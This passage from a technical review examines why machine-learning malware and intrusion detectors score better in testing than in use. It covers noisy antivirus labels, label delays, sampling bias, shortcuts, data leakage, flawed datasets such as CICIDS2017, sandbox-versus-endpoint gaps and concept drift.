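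Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared such tools with human experts in *AndroTruth* and got a much worse result. They collected 8,172 malicious Android apps whose families appear in published technical reports, and ran AVClass2 and ClarAVy on them. Among the apps that both tools named, the tools agreed with each other but not with the experts on 25%. Classifiers trained on the experts' labels reached over 96% accuracy, while those trained on labels derived from antivirus engines reached only about 60% when graded against the experts' labels.

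Some of that loss may come only from differences in naming. If a tool groups the right apps together but gives the group a different name than the experts do, every app in it counts as an error. Bai and colleagues found that keeping only ClarAVy's more confident labels improved the grouping, but these labels could not replace expert labels where the exact name mattered. Experts make mistakes too. One app is called Youzicheng in a Kaspersky report and Cookiethief in an IBM report, and Bai and colleagues left it out because they couldn't tell which name was right.

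Family names reconciled from antivirus engines' labels also change when the engines change those labels, as *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* found in a large measurement. For some files, the engines give hardly any names to reconcile, and only 9.6% of the programs in *MASCOT* got a family name at all.

### The apps that tests leave out

About 13% of the apps in AndroZoo had one to three detections when Pendlebury and colleagues built their dataset. They excluded these "grayware" apps because labeling them either malicious or benign could disadvantage classifiers whose designers had used a different threshold. This is a fair reason when comparing classifiers, but a weaker one when estimating how well a classifier would do in use, where it has to judge these apps too.

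Suppose a detector correctly classifies 98% of the apps outside the grey zone, and 13% of all apps are inside it. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% (0.87 × 98%), if it gets all the grey apps wrong, to just over 98%, if it gets them all right. The usual test would give the same result in both cases.

The excluded apps are the hardest to label. They include harmless apps that one or two engines flagged by mistake, disputed adware, and new malware that few engines have caught yet. In Salem's data, older malicious apps had 15 to 20 detections on average, but those from 2019 had about seven. Excluding apps with few detections therefore tends to remove recent malware, which is the most important malware to catch.

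There is less evidence that these apps are the hardest for a detector to classify. Haque and colleagues tested models on malware with exactly four detections, then exactly five, and so on up to 13, using the same harmless apps each time. Average scores hardly changed. But the experiment didn't include apps with one to three detections, and each model was trained and tested on malware with the same number of detections. It therefore doesn't show how well a model trained on clear cases classifies unclear ones.

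Raising the threshold excludes more apps. In Haque and colleagues' data, raising it from four detections to ten would remove 58% of the malware. A better approach would be to keep the grey apps out of the main score, have experts label a random sample of them, and report the detector's results on that sample separately.

### What a day's delay does

Even a correct label may arrive too late to be useful. Ceschin and colleagues tested what happens without the instant labels that *Fast & Furious* assumes.

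The experiment used apps from AndroZoo and an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that keeps learning as new labelled examples arrive. The forest received each app's label *N* days late. The experiment compared results with and without ADWIN, a drift detector that checks for changes in the data. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and compares the averages of its older and newer parts. If they differ by more than a set amount, ADWIN discards the older part, and the model retrains on what remains.

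ADWIN improved detection a lot when labels arrived instantly. When labels arrived just one day late, both versions of the forest got much worse, and the one without ADWIN did better overall. The precision of the version with ADWIN fell by half.

ADWIN needs labels to count the model's errors. When labels are late, it detects a change late, and the data it keeps for retraining are already out of date. Ceschin and colleagues say this is why the model then misses more malware.

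A one-day delay in labels has a surprisingly large effect, possibly because near-identical apps arrive in batches. With instant labels, a model could learn from the first copy and recognize the rest, so a test would reward it for something no real system could do. The experiment covers one collection, one type of model and one drift detector, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

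Real labeling delays are much longer than a day. Ceschin and colleagues cite a study that scanned malware on VirusTotal for 30 consecutive days and found that antivirus engines took about 19 days to detect most of the threats. Expert reports take longer still. Only 11% of the apps in *AndroTruth* appeared in a public report within 30 days of reaching VirusTotal, and 28% took more than a year. Antivirus companies may have known about the apps earlier.

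Some systems avoid waiting for labels by training on their own predictions. But the model then learns its own mistakes, and Ceschin and colleagues warn that it also becomes easier to poison.

### Remedies

Waiting is the simplest remedy. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days, which exposes most of the brief label changes with little delay. After a year, engines should detect more of the malware they missed at first, so waiting that long makes sense for a research dataset. A detector in use needs labels for new attacks much sooner.

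Repeated scanning is also slow. Salem's academic licence allowed 20,000 requests a day, so rescanning a million apps once would take 50 days. *RawMal-TF* gave up on labelling its files through VirusTotal because the free service's limits were too strict.

Noise-robust training is meant to limit the damage from wrong labels, for instance by giving less weight to examples that don't fit the rest. It can help with scattered mistakes, but an unusual app with a correct label can look just like an app with a wrong one. And if nearly all obfuscated software is labeled malicious, the harmless programs among it won't stand out as mislabeled.

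*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) compares several ways to find suspicious labels in the related task of predicting which apps Google will remove from its store. So few of the original labels were wrong that training on them did not badly hurt the model's predictions. The paper doesn't recommend deleting or reversing the suspicious labels to improve predictions. The test labels also contain errors, which can distort the scores. If 5% are wrong, a perfect detector scores 95%, while one that has learned the same mistakes can score 100%.

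Checking apps by hand is the best way around this, but it is too slow for a whole collection. Salem suggests keeping a small set of hand-checked apps and using it to find the threshold that currently works best. New malware has to be added to the set regularly, because thresholds that suit old malware are too high for recent apps. Experts can also check a random sample of the apps that no engine flagged. If they examine 300 and find no malware, the share of malware among all the unflagged apps is probably below about 1%.

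LLMs could reduce the work these checks take by reading an app's code or summarising a technical report. In *MASCOT*, an LLM only helped to get malware source code to compile, and VirusTotal supplied the labels. *MASCOT* argues that the worst outcome would be a missing label, because the LLM did not decide what was malicious. An LLM that assigns labels can get them wrong, and it will probably repeat the engines' shared mistakes if it works from their reports. Reading the code would give a more independent opinion. Researchers would need to test the accuracy of that opinion against expert labels, preferably for apps with no published analysis, since an LLM may have seen the public reports in its training data.

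## Test data that make a detector look better than it is

Even with perfect labels, a detector can score higher in testing than it ever will in use. Common causes are sampling bias (unrepresentative data), shortcuts (features that reveal the label but are unrelated to the threat), leakage (information the model would lack in use) and weak baselines (rival methods so poor, or so similar to the new one, that beating them proves little).

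Sampling bias often produces shortcuts. Few sources contain many examples of both harmless and malicious items, so researchers tend to collect the two classes from different sources. Any difference between the sources then separates the classes too. For example, if most attacks in a dataset come from one range of network addresses, a detector can learn to recognize those addresses without learning anything about the attacks.

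Ceschin and colleagues treat leakage mainly as training on data from the future. *Dos and Don'ts*, by Arp and colleagues, lists several other forms, such as choosing features by looking at the test data or computing word-frequency weights on the whole dataset before splitting it. The list also includes removing difficult items, such as apps with few detections or programs that fail to run in the analysis system.

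### Malware from one market, harmless apps from another

About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten antivirus engines flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores this will probably end up with harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

Arp and colleagues measured the effect with two datasets that shared the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina to one dataset, and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on each, first with DREBIN's features and then with those of another detector, OPSEQS.

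| | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---:|---:|
| DREBIN, recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| DREBIN, precision | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| DREBIN, accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| OPSEQS, recall | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| OPSEQS, precision | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |

When the malware came from Google Play, DREBIN missed 15.4% of it, more than four times the share it missed before. Accuracy barely changed because ten out of eleven apps were harmless.

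The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, although it shows only where an app comes from, not what it does.

Another of their experiments suggests that Chinese malware isn't inherently easier to detect. They trained DREBIN on 10,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps from one market at a time. Recall was 0.801 for Anzhi and 0.762 for AppChina, compared with 0.846 for Google Play. So the Chinese malware was easy to detect only when all the harmless apps came from somewhere else.

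### A neural network against a packet count

Kitsune is an intrusion detector for small networks. It computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and do badly on anything unusual. A final autoencoder combines their results into an anomaly score.

Kitsune's developers published a 119-minute recording of traffic on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine internet-connected devices. After 74 minutes, Mirai, malware that takes over such devices, starts spreading on the network. Arp and colleagues noticed that the number of packets changed sharply when the attack began. All harmless activity also seemed to stop then, which is odd for a network with 12 devices and may be an artefact of how the data were put together.

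They therefore tried a rule with a single feature, the number of packets in a sliding ten-second window. The rule comes from the boxplot, a standard chart for spotting outliers. It extends the range containing the middle half of the normal values by one and a half times its width in each direction, and flags anything outside. If the middle half of normal windows had between 1,000 and 1,400 packets, for example, the rule would flag any window with fewer than 400 or more than 2,000.

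At a false-positive rate of 0.001, Kitsune had a recall of 0.882 and the packet count had a recall of 0.996. With no false positives, Kitsune's recall fell to 0.873 and the packet count's stayed at 0.996.

Counting packets is far simpler than Kitsune and does better on this recording, so the recording can't show whether Kitsune's complexity is useful. The original evaluation would have revealed this problem if it had included such a simple baseline. In a real network, counting packets would be a poor way to find Mirai, because the attack would probably be a tiny share of the traffic and hardly change the count. Kitsune may also detect other attacks that the count would miss.

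### Programmers' unused code

Authorship attribution uses a program's style to work out who wrote it, and investigators can use it to link malware to its developers. Researchers often test it on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. All contestants solve the same problems, so a classifier can't identify them by what their code does.

Arp and colleagues examined 1,632 files from the 2017 contest, written by 204 authors who had each solved the same eight problems. To save time, most authors pasted a personal template into every entry, and much of the template often went unused. The files are a biased sample, because programmers outside a contest rarely work like that. The templates also create a shortcut, since a classifier can recognise an author by the template alone.

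Researchers wrote a tool that deletes unused code and tested two leading attribution methods with it. When they deleted the unused code from the test files only, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, accuracy fell by only 6% for one method and 7% for the other, compared with the original.

The fall of 48% shows how heavily the trained classifiers relied on the templates, while the 6 to 7% shows how much accuracy the templates had added beyond what the classifiers could get from the rest of the code. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, warn against confusing the two, because changing only the test data also gives a model input unlike anything it was trained on. When they blanked out the network addresses in one dataset's test data, two traffic classifiers lost 11 to 13 points of F1 (on a scale of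 0 to 100), but retraining on blanked data recovered nearly all of the loss.

The templates are good evidence of who wrote another contest entry but probably useless for identifying the author of a piece of malware, so whether they count as a shortcut depends on the purpose.

### Errors in the standard intrusion datasets

Real network traffic contains private information, so researchers mostly share simulated traffic. For years many used KDD'99, a dataset from a 1999 data-mining competition. *Intrusion Detection with Machine Learning Using Open-Sourced Datasets* (2021) cites an analysis that found major faults in KDD'99 that affect models' results. NSL-KDD, a restructured version from 2009, fixed some of them. But in 2000 the researcher John McHugh had already raised the more basic objection that accurately simulating a real network might be impossible.

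CICIDS2017 was meant to be a more modern replacement. It contains five days of traffic with 14 types of attack, both as raw packets and as flows, which are summaries of the packets in each connection. A program called CICFlowMeter calculated about 80 features for each flow.

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reports systematic errors in both the flows and the labels. One error was that CICFlowMeter ended a flow at the first FIN packet. A computer sends this packet when it has finished its side of a connection, but the other computer might still be sending. The remaining packets could then become a separate "flow" that matches no real connection. Engelen and colleagues corrected this in their own version of the program.

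Other audits found more errors in CICIDS2017. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, reported duplicated and miscalculated features, misidentified protocols and doubtful labels, and wrote a replacement for CICFlowMeter. Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, found mistakes in the labels and the packet capture itself. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the checks to the dataset's successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

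Researchers could repair many of these errors by recalculating the flows from the raw packets, which were available. But there are now several versions of the dataset, and results on different versions aren't comparable. Comparing results was already a problem before the corrections spread. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared papers that had used CICIDS2017 and found that no two had tested on the same set of classes, since some merged attack types and others dropped them.

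The corrected data still have limits that recalculation cannot remove. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which still lists CICIDS2017 among the most used benchmarks, starts from the corrected version and also removes duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. About 1.7 million flows remain, but only 104 are web attacks. Of those, 32 are used for testing, so missing one lowers recall for web attacks by about three percentage points. Attacks make up about 16% of all flows, a far larger share than on most networks. All the flows come from one simulated network during one week of 2017.

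### Packets from the same connection

Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, but a classifier may still be able to tell which website or app produced it, or whether it comes from malware. The reported accuracy of several large neural networks for this task was as high as 98%, and some of their developers suggested that the models find patterns in the encrypted content. Researchers have re-tested these models since 2025 and found leakage and shortcuts.

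*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) tested ET-BERT, one of the best-known models, on traffic from 120 websites. The model was 97.4% accurate when the researchers split individual packets at random between training and test data, as its developers had done. When the researchers kept all packets from a connection together in either the training or the test data, accuracy fell to 28.0%.

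This happens because each packet carries a sequence number, which starts at a random value for each TCP connection and rises as data are sent. If the training data contain packets numbered 3,000,000 and 3,002,000 from one website, a test packet numbered 3,001,000 almost certainly belongs to the same connection, and so to the same website. In use, the model would classify packets from new connections, which start at new random numbers.

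Some of the fall from 97.4% to 28.0% may have come from a change to the training data, which Zhao and colleagues also cut to equal numbers of packets per website for the stricter test. In a related task, ET-BERT did better when they restored the original proportions. But in another experiment, they kept the random split and replaced only the counters and timestamps, in both training and test data. Accuracy was 52.2%, so the counters clearly mattered a lot.

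Simple baselines did well here too. LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, used packet-header fields that the researchers had picked by hand. It averaged an F1 score of 0.82 on the stricter test, compared with 0.22 for ET-BERT. Most of that lead depended on network addresses, and without them LightGBM scored 0.41. An address can identify a website well, but only until it moves to another server.

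Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues found in *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (2025) that 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016, a popular dataset for classifying encrypted traffic, were not encrypted. In USTC-TFC2016, which contains malware traffic, 94.7% were not encrypted.

They also ran 348 experiments on newer, encrypted data, each time hiding some part of the packets and retraining. Without addresses, counters and similar fields, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.59, and that of a similar model, YaTC, from 0.93 to 0.68. With only the encrypted content, ET-BERT's accuracy at telling ten websites apart was 0.09 to 0.14, about as good as guessing. YaTC did somewhat better than chance, but its accuracy rose when they overwrote the content with a constant and left only its length, so it had apparently learned only from the length of the messages.

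Separating connections still leaves the same computers in both training and test data, so Yu and colleagues also separated the computers that start the connections. YaTC's F1 score fell from 78 to 23 (out of 100) on ISCXVPN2016 and from 99 to 75 on USTC-TFC2016. A linear classifier's score fell by 31 points on ISCXVPN2016 and by a similar amount to YaTC's on USTC-TFC2016.

How strictly to separate training and test data depends on where the detector will be used. A company that monitors its own network will see the same computers every day, so a test with only unfamiliar computers may make the detector look worse than it is. That test is more realistic for a product that many companies will install.

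Some newer papers use stricter methods. *ProtoTab* (2026) keeps connections together when splitting the data, and *Traffic-CBM* (2026) removes information that reveals the label, both for its own model and for all the models it is compared with. But it still uses ISCXVPN2016 and USTC-TFC2016 among its datasets.

### From the sandbox to real computers

Behavioural malware detectors usually learn from traces, which are recordings of what programs do in a sealed test environment, or sandbox. But running every new program in a sandbox before the user can open it would take too long, so an antivirus product has to judge each program's behaviour on the user's own computer, or endpoint.

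Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured what difference this makes. They had about a million traces that an antivirus company recorded on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries in the first half of 2018. The traces came from about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs. The company's earlier checks had not been able to decide about any of these programs. Kaya and colleagues also collected traces from two commercial sandboxes from about the same period, and tested three published types of detector. These are the best results at a false-positive rate of 1%:

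| Training traces | Test traces | Recall |
|---|---|---:|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | about 17% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | about 49% |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of programs. On endpoints, signatures and other quick checks catch the easy cases first, leaving the difficult ones to the behavioural detector. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test to contain a similar mix of programs, recall fell from 95% to about 60%. The endpoint data also had more disputed programs, meaning those flagged by between one and 19 antivirus engines. These made up 27.7% of the endpoint data, compared with 15.9% of the sandbox data, and many studies leave them out.

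Much malware stops running when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short trace. A detector can then learn that short traces mean malware. This works well in the sandbox but fails on real computers, where the malware keeps running. Sandbox traces are also too uniform. Related programs behave almost identically in a sandbox, while the same program can behave very differently on two customers' computers.

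The 17% is the recall of one layer on programs that had already passed the others, so it does not mean that antivirus products miss 83% of malware. The data are from 2018 and a single company, and the endpoint test had only about 400 malicious programs.

Because there were so few endpoint traces, Kaya and colleagues used the test data to choose the best versions of each detector, which is a form of leakage. The 17% recall came from versions chosen on endpoint traces. When they chose versions of the same detector on sandbox traces, recall was 11 to 14%, so the true gap is probably a little wider than the table shows.

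They tried to close the gap by training detectors to give the same verdict on different traces of one program, and by making the training data more like the difficult cases. Recall rose from 17% to 22% for detectors trained on sandbox traces and from 49% to 52% for those trained on endpoint traces. Training on endpoint traces instead of sandbox traces helped far more than any of these techniques.

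### Test questions in an LLM's training data

Researchers who train a model from scratch can keep the test data out of its training data. This is harder with an LLM, because another company has usually trained it on huge amounts of text from the internet, often without saying exactly what text it used. Public test sets are frequently on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the LLM may have been trained on them.

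*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) measured leakage at a later stage, fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing LLM further for a particular task. Deliberately adding 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. Readers could easily mistake an increase of that size for a real improvement over an earlier method.

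The experiment doesn't measure the effect of leakage in the LLM's original training. The LLM may have seen a test item only once during that training, among a huge amount of other text, or many times in copies. Test data published after the LLM's training ended avoid this problem only until developers train the next model.

### Finding these faults and fixing them

Explanation tools estimate how much each feature contributed to a verdict. Arp and colleagues used them to find the Google Play address. For a linear model such as DREBIN, reading the weights is enough. But a person still has to notice that a feature is irrelevant, which is easy when the feature is a web address and much harder when a neural network works on raw bytes.

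The usual check for shortcuts, which is to remove one feature and see whether the score drops, can also miss them. On ISCXVPN2016, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier only on the destination port, a number that directs a packet to the right program. Its F1 score fell by 48 points when they stopped connections from appearing in both the training and test data, so the port was clearly a shortcut. But removing the port from a classifier that had all the fields lowered the score by only 0.1 points, presumably because other fields supplied the same information. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) instead searches traffic datasets for fields whose values are closely associated with the labels. This can find possible shortcuts before anyone trains a large model, though a close association may also be a real sign of an attack.

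Simple baselines take very little work and should be standard. If counting packets solves the task, the dataset is too easy to show that a neural network is needed. The dataset may still be too easy if counting packets fails, because it can have shortcuts that only a complex model can use. A baseline may also score well by using a shortcut, as LightGBM did with network addresses.

Data from a second source are the best of the three tests if researchers use them properly. When malware comes from one source and harmless apps from another, a detector can learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognizing malware. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend testing on each source separately, with both classes from the same place. The second source also has to differ from the first in relevant ways. When Kaya and colleagues trained a detector on traces from one sandbox and tested it on another,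 recall dropped to between 48% and 70%. That test exposed a weakness, but training on both sandboxes hardly improved results on endpoints, because the sandboxes were too similar.

Careful researchers can remove most leakage by setting the test data aside at the start, and they can always add a better baseline. Sampling bias is harder to fix. Statisticians can correct for it if they know how likely each item was to enter the collection. For example, if a collection contains half of the malicious apps in one market and a tenth of those in another, counting each app from the first market twice and each app from the second ten times would restore the right proportions. In security, hardly anyone knows these probabilities, because nobody knows how much malware remains undiscovered. Weighting also can't correct for a type of malware that is missing from the collection altogether.

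Antivirus companies hold most of the more representative data, because they can record what happens on their customers' computers. Few academic researchers have access to these records. Even a company's records cover only its customers and the programs that its other checks let through.

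## Concept drift and the tests that hide it

Software changes, so a dataset that represents this year's software well can be a poor guide to next year's. This change, known as concept drift, usually makes a detector miss more malware as it ages, and the most common way of testing detectors hides the drift.

### Three things that can change

Let *x* stand for an item's features and *y* for its correct label. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of meeting each combination of features and label. Drift means that this distribution differs between two points in time. It equals P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*), and also P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*), so a researcher can look for the change in three places:

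- P(*x*), the mix of features. When app developers switch to a new advertising library, its function names turn up in thousands of apps, harmless and malicious. The correct verdict for each combination of features stays the same, but the detector now meets combinations that its training data barely covered.
- P(*y*), the base rate. If criminals flood the app markets with copies of one fake game, the malicious share might double for a month.
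- P(*y* given *x*), the meaning of the features. Permission to read text messages could be a strong sign of malware until banks' apps start using it to pick up login codes.

These changes usually occur together. For example, a string might occur in 60% of malicious apps and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of all apps are malicious, an app with this string is malicious with a probability of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.018), or 77%. If only 1% are malicious, the probability is 23%. The lower base rate makes the string rarer and an app that contains it less likely to be malicious, even though neither kind of app has changed.

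*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) uses an older classification that gives three reasons why malware changes. In natural evolution, malware writers fix bugs or add functions. In environmental evolution, a new compiler or library changes the finished file even if the writers don't change their own code. In polymorphic evolution, they disguise the code, for example by encrypting it, to get past detectors.

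### What drift is easily confused with

Concept evolution is the appearance of new classes, which for malware usually means new families. A program that classifies malware by family then needs a label that was not in its training data. For a detector that only separates malicious from harmless software, the two labels stay the same, and a new family is just one cause of drift.

New malware families are a large part of the problem on Android. In LAMDA, Haque and colleagues' dataset of a million apps, about 41% of the malicious apps share a family with no other app in the dataset. Only ten families appear in every year up to 2024. Several of these, such as Airpush and Plankton, kept fairly stable features, while Umpay and FakeApp changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. So a detector can also start missing apps from an old family, though this seems to vary a lot between families.

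In evasion, an attacker targets a particular trained detector, while drift happens even if nobody is targeting it. The two can look identical in the data, because a malware author who disguises a program to get past one antivirus product also changes the input to every other detector. The cause still matters because an attacker working against one model can also respond to its next version.

Harmless software also changes, and by some measures it changes more than malware. *McNdroid*, which covers almost the same years as LAMDA, compares each year's feature distributions with those of 2013. Harmless apps moved further from their 2013 distribution than malicious apps did, especially in features that describe which functions call each other. The false-positive rate nevertheless fell slightly when Haque and colleagues tested old detectors on newer apps, while the share of missed malware rose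 steeply. Kalný and colleagues also cite an earlier Android study in which changes in harmless apps had very little effect on performance.

These findings are compatible if new harmless apps differ from old harmless apps without resembling old malware. The detector then still classifies them as harmless, whether or not it has a sound basis for doing so. The amount of change in P(*x*) is therefore a poor measure of the damage drift has done.

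### Training on the future

Researchers often test a detector by cross-validation. They divide a dataset at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set, then average the scores. This works well for photographs of cats, but with malware from 2014 to 2016, a model classifying an app from March 2014 may have been trained on apps that appeared two years later.

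This form of leakage is especially harmful because malware comes in families. In use, a detector has to judge the first members of a new family without having seen any others. A random split almost certainly puts some members of every large family in the training data, so the detector only has to recognise more members of families it has already seen.

Leakage can also enter through smaller decisions. Ceschin and colleagues describe how oversampling can blend apps from different years and put features from 2016 into a synthetic example supposed to date from 2014. They also point out that the public DREBIN dataset doesn't include the dates its apps appeared. Anyone who wants to test on it in chronological order has to find the dates elsewhere.

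In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every item in the training data must be older than every item in the test data.
2. Malicious and harmless items must come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in actual use.

The second rule prevents a shortcut. If the malware dates from 2012 and the harmless apps from 2016, a model can separate them by looking for functions that Android didn't have in 2012. The third rule requires an estimate of the share of software that is malware. For Android, Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates from 6% to 18.8% and settled on 10%. Other areas need other figures. In the extended version of their study, they note that malware was the majority in one measurement of program downloads.

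They then tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. MaMaDroid is a detector that summarises how an app moves from one function call to the next. The table gives F1 scores for tests in which the training and testing data had the same share of malware.

| Test | Share of malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random cross-validation | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random cross-validation | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
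| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 10% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 under the conditions closest to its original test, and 0.58 when the apps were put in chronological order. MaMaDroid's originally reported F1 score was as high as 0.99, on data with 86% malware. It scored 0.97 in a similar test here. Using a realistic share of malware lowered that to 0.83, and putting the apps in chronological order lowered it to 0.32.

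The F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 in the last row are no real improvement on flagging every app as malware. If 90% of the test apps are malicious, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, which gives an F1 score of 0.95. With 10% malware, the same detector scores only 0.18. A test with too much malware can therefore hide drift completely, even if the researchers put the apps in chronological order.

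The scores of 0.58 and 0.32 show how much of the original score depended on training with samples newer than the ones being tested. They are not estimates of how well a maintained product works, because few companies would leave a detector unchanged for two years.

### One number for a whole period

A detector that ages has no single F1 score. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed the area under time, or AUT, which is the average area under a metric's curve over the test period:

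AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f*(*k*) is the metric in month *k*, and *N* is the number of months. If the monthly F1 scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average of the first two is 0.8 and the average of the last two is 0.6. The AUT is half their sum, or 0.7.

Area under time (AUT) is close to an ordinary average of a detector's monthly scores, except that the first and last months count half as much as the others. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, while the same scores in the order 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 give 0.65. A detector that stays at 0.7 also gets 0.7, as does one that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, so readers need the monthly curve to know whether a detector is getting worse.

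AUT changed the ranking of the detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared. MaMaDroid had the highest published F1 score, but its AUT over 24 months was only 0.32, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. Random cross-validation with the right share of malware would have put DREBIN and the neural network about level. DREBIN was better for the first few months, which matters if the operator plans to retrain soon.

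### Two fair tests with different answers

The three rules remove the worst errors, but results can still depend on the choice of dataset. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared five detectors on two datasets of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both follow the rules. Over the years the datasets share, 2014 to 2018, all five detectors consistently scored higher on APIGraph.

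The datasets differ in several ways that might explain this. APIGraph counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, while Transcendent required four, so APIGraph's malware is probably easier to recognise. Its malware also comes from a malware collection and its harmless apps from Google Play, so the detectors may have learned to tell the sources apart. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced those of 2014, but APIGraph shows no clear trend of this kind.

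The dates themselves can also be wrong. Many researchers date an app by the last change to its code file, because that date is stored in the app. Chow and colleagues found that AndroZoo kept adding malware years after the date in the malware's code. If an app is dated 2016 but criminals released it in 2018, a researcher who sorts by date will train on it and then test on apps from 2017. The test appears to follow the first rule, but the model has trained on an app released after the test period.

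Chow and colleagues therefore re-sorted the apps in Transcendent by the day AndroZoo had collected them, which for Google Play is typically within five days of publication. They trained the five detectors on 2016 and tested them on the next two years. All five got noticeably worse during 2017 and the first half of 2018, although their performance had looked stable when the apps were sorted by the dates from the code files. The dates in Windows programs can also be unreliable. Kalný and colleagues dropped about 10% of their samples because the dates in the files didn't fit the dates on which VirusTotal first received them.

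Results also depend on the choice of training year, an effect Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". One detector may beat another when both are trained on data from 2014 but lose when both are trained on data from 2015. The training year may be unusually informative, or the following year may bring unusually little change. AUT doesn't correct for this, since it summarises only one split. Repeating the comparison with several training years takes more work, but it would show whether a small lead persists.

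### Twelve years of Android apps

LAMDA and *McNdroid* let researchers measure drift over a much longer period. Both cover 2013 to 2025 except 2015, for which AndroZoo had too few usable entries. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for LightGBM, a tree-based method. The models were not retrained after the first period. The figures after ± are standard deviations across years and repeated runs.

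| Dataset and features | Close to training | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LAMDA, static | 97.5 ± 0.2 | 59.5 ± 28.2 | 47.2 ± 27.3 |
| *McNdroid*, static | 91.6 ± 5.5 | 40.3 ± 31.8 | 35.7 ± 24.3 |
| *McNdroid*, combined | 92.6 ± 4.5 | 39.7 ± 28.6 | 47.9 ± 27.1 |

In LAMDA, almost all of the loss comes from missed malware. LightGBM missed 1.7% of the malicious apps at first, 51% in 2016 and 2017, and 64% after that, while its false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. An operator who watched only for complaints about false alarms would think the detector was improving.

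The first figure for LAMDA is probably a little too high. Haque and colleagues trained on 2013 and 2014 but held out December of each year for testing, so they tested the model on apps from December 2013 after training it on most of 2014. They also chose the features using apps from all years, which favours strings that would stay common. *McNdroid* avoids both problems by training on 2013, testing on 2014 and choosing its static features from the 2013 training data only. That may be one reason for its lower scores, but the two datasets contain different apps, so we can't tell from the comparison how much difference it made.

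The standard deviations are large, mostly because scores differ between years. The middle column covers only two years, so its mean of 59.5 and standard deviation of 28.2 imply scores near 87 for 2016 and 32 for 2017, consistent with the sharp drop Haque and colleagues describe. Scores recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, then fell again from 2023 to 2024. Drift doesn't degrade a detector at a steady rate, so an eight-year average is a poor guide to its performance in any single year.

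Part of the fall has nothing to do with the detector. Haque and colleagues wanted 50,000 malicious apps a year, but in AndroZoo they could find only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. Suppose a detector always catches 36% of malware and flags 1.3% of harmless apps, which are LightGBM's averages for 2018 to 2025:

| Malicious apps in the test data | F1 score |
|---|---:|
| 50%, the intended share | 52 |
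| 1.6%, the share in 2024 | 34 |
| 0.05%, the share in 2025 | 3 |

The detector is the same in every row, but its precision falls sharply as malware gets rarer. That scarcity reflects how the apps were collected more than how common Android malware is, because recent apps often had fewer than the four detections that LAMDA requires to label an app as malware. *McNdroid* uses the same source and labelling rule, so its later scores are probably affected in the same way.

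These data still show drift, because two measures that don't depend on the share of malware also fell. Recall dropped from 98% to 36%, and the area under the ROC curve dropped from 0.996 to 0.78. Haque and colleagues also ran LightGBM on APIGraph, with training data from 2012. The F1 score fell from 86 to 67 and then stayed at 68 for 2015 to 2018. An operator could predict very different rates of detector aging from the two datasets.

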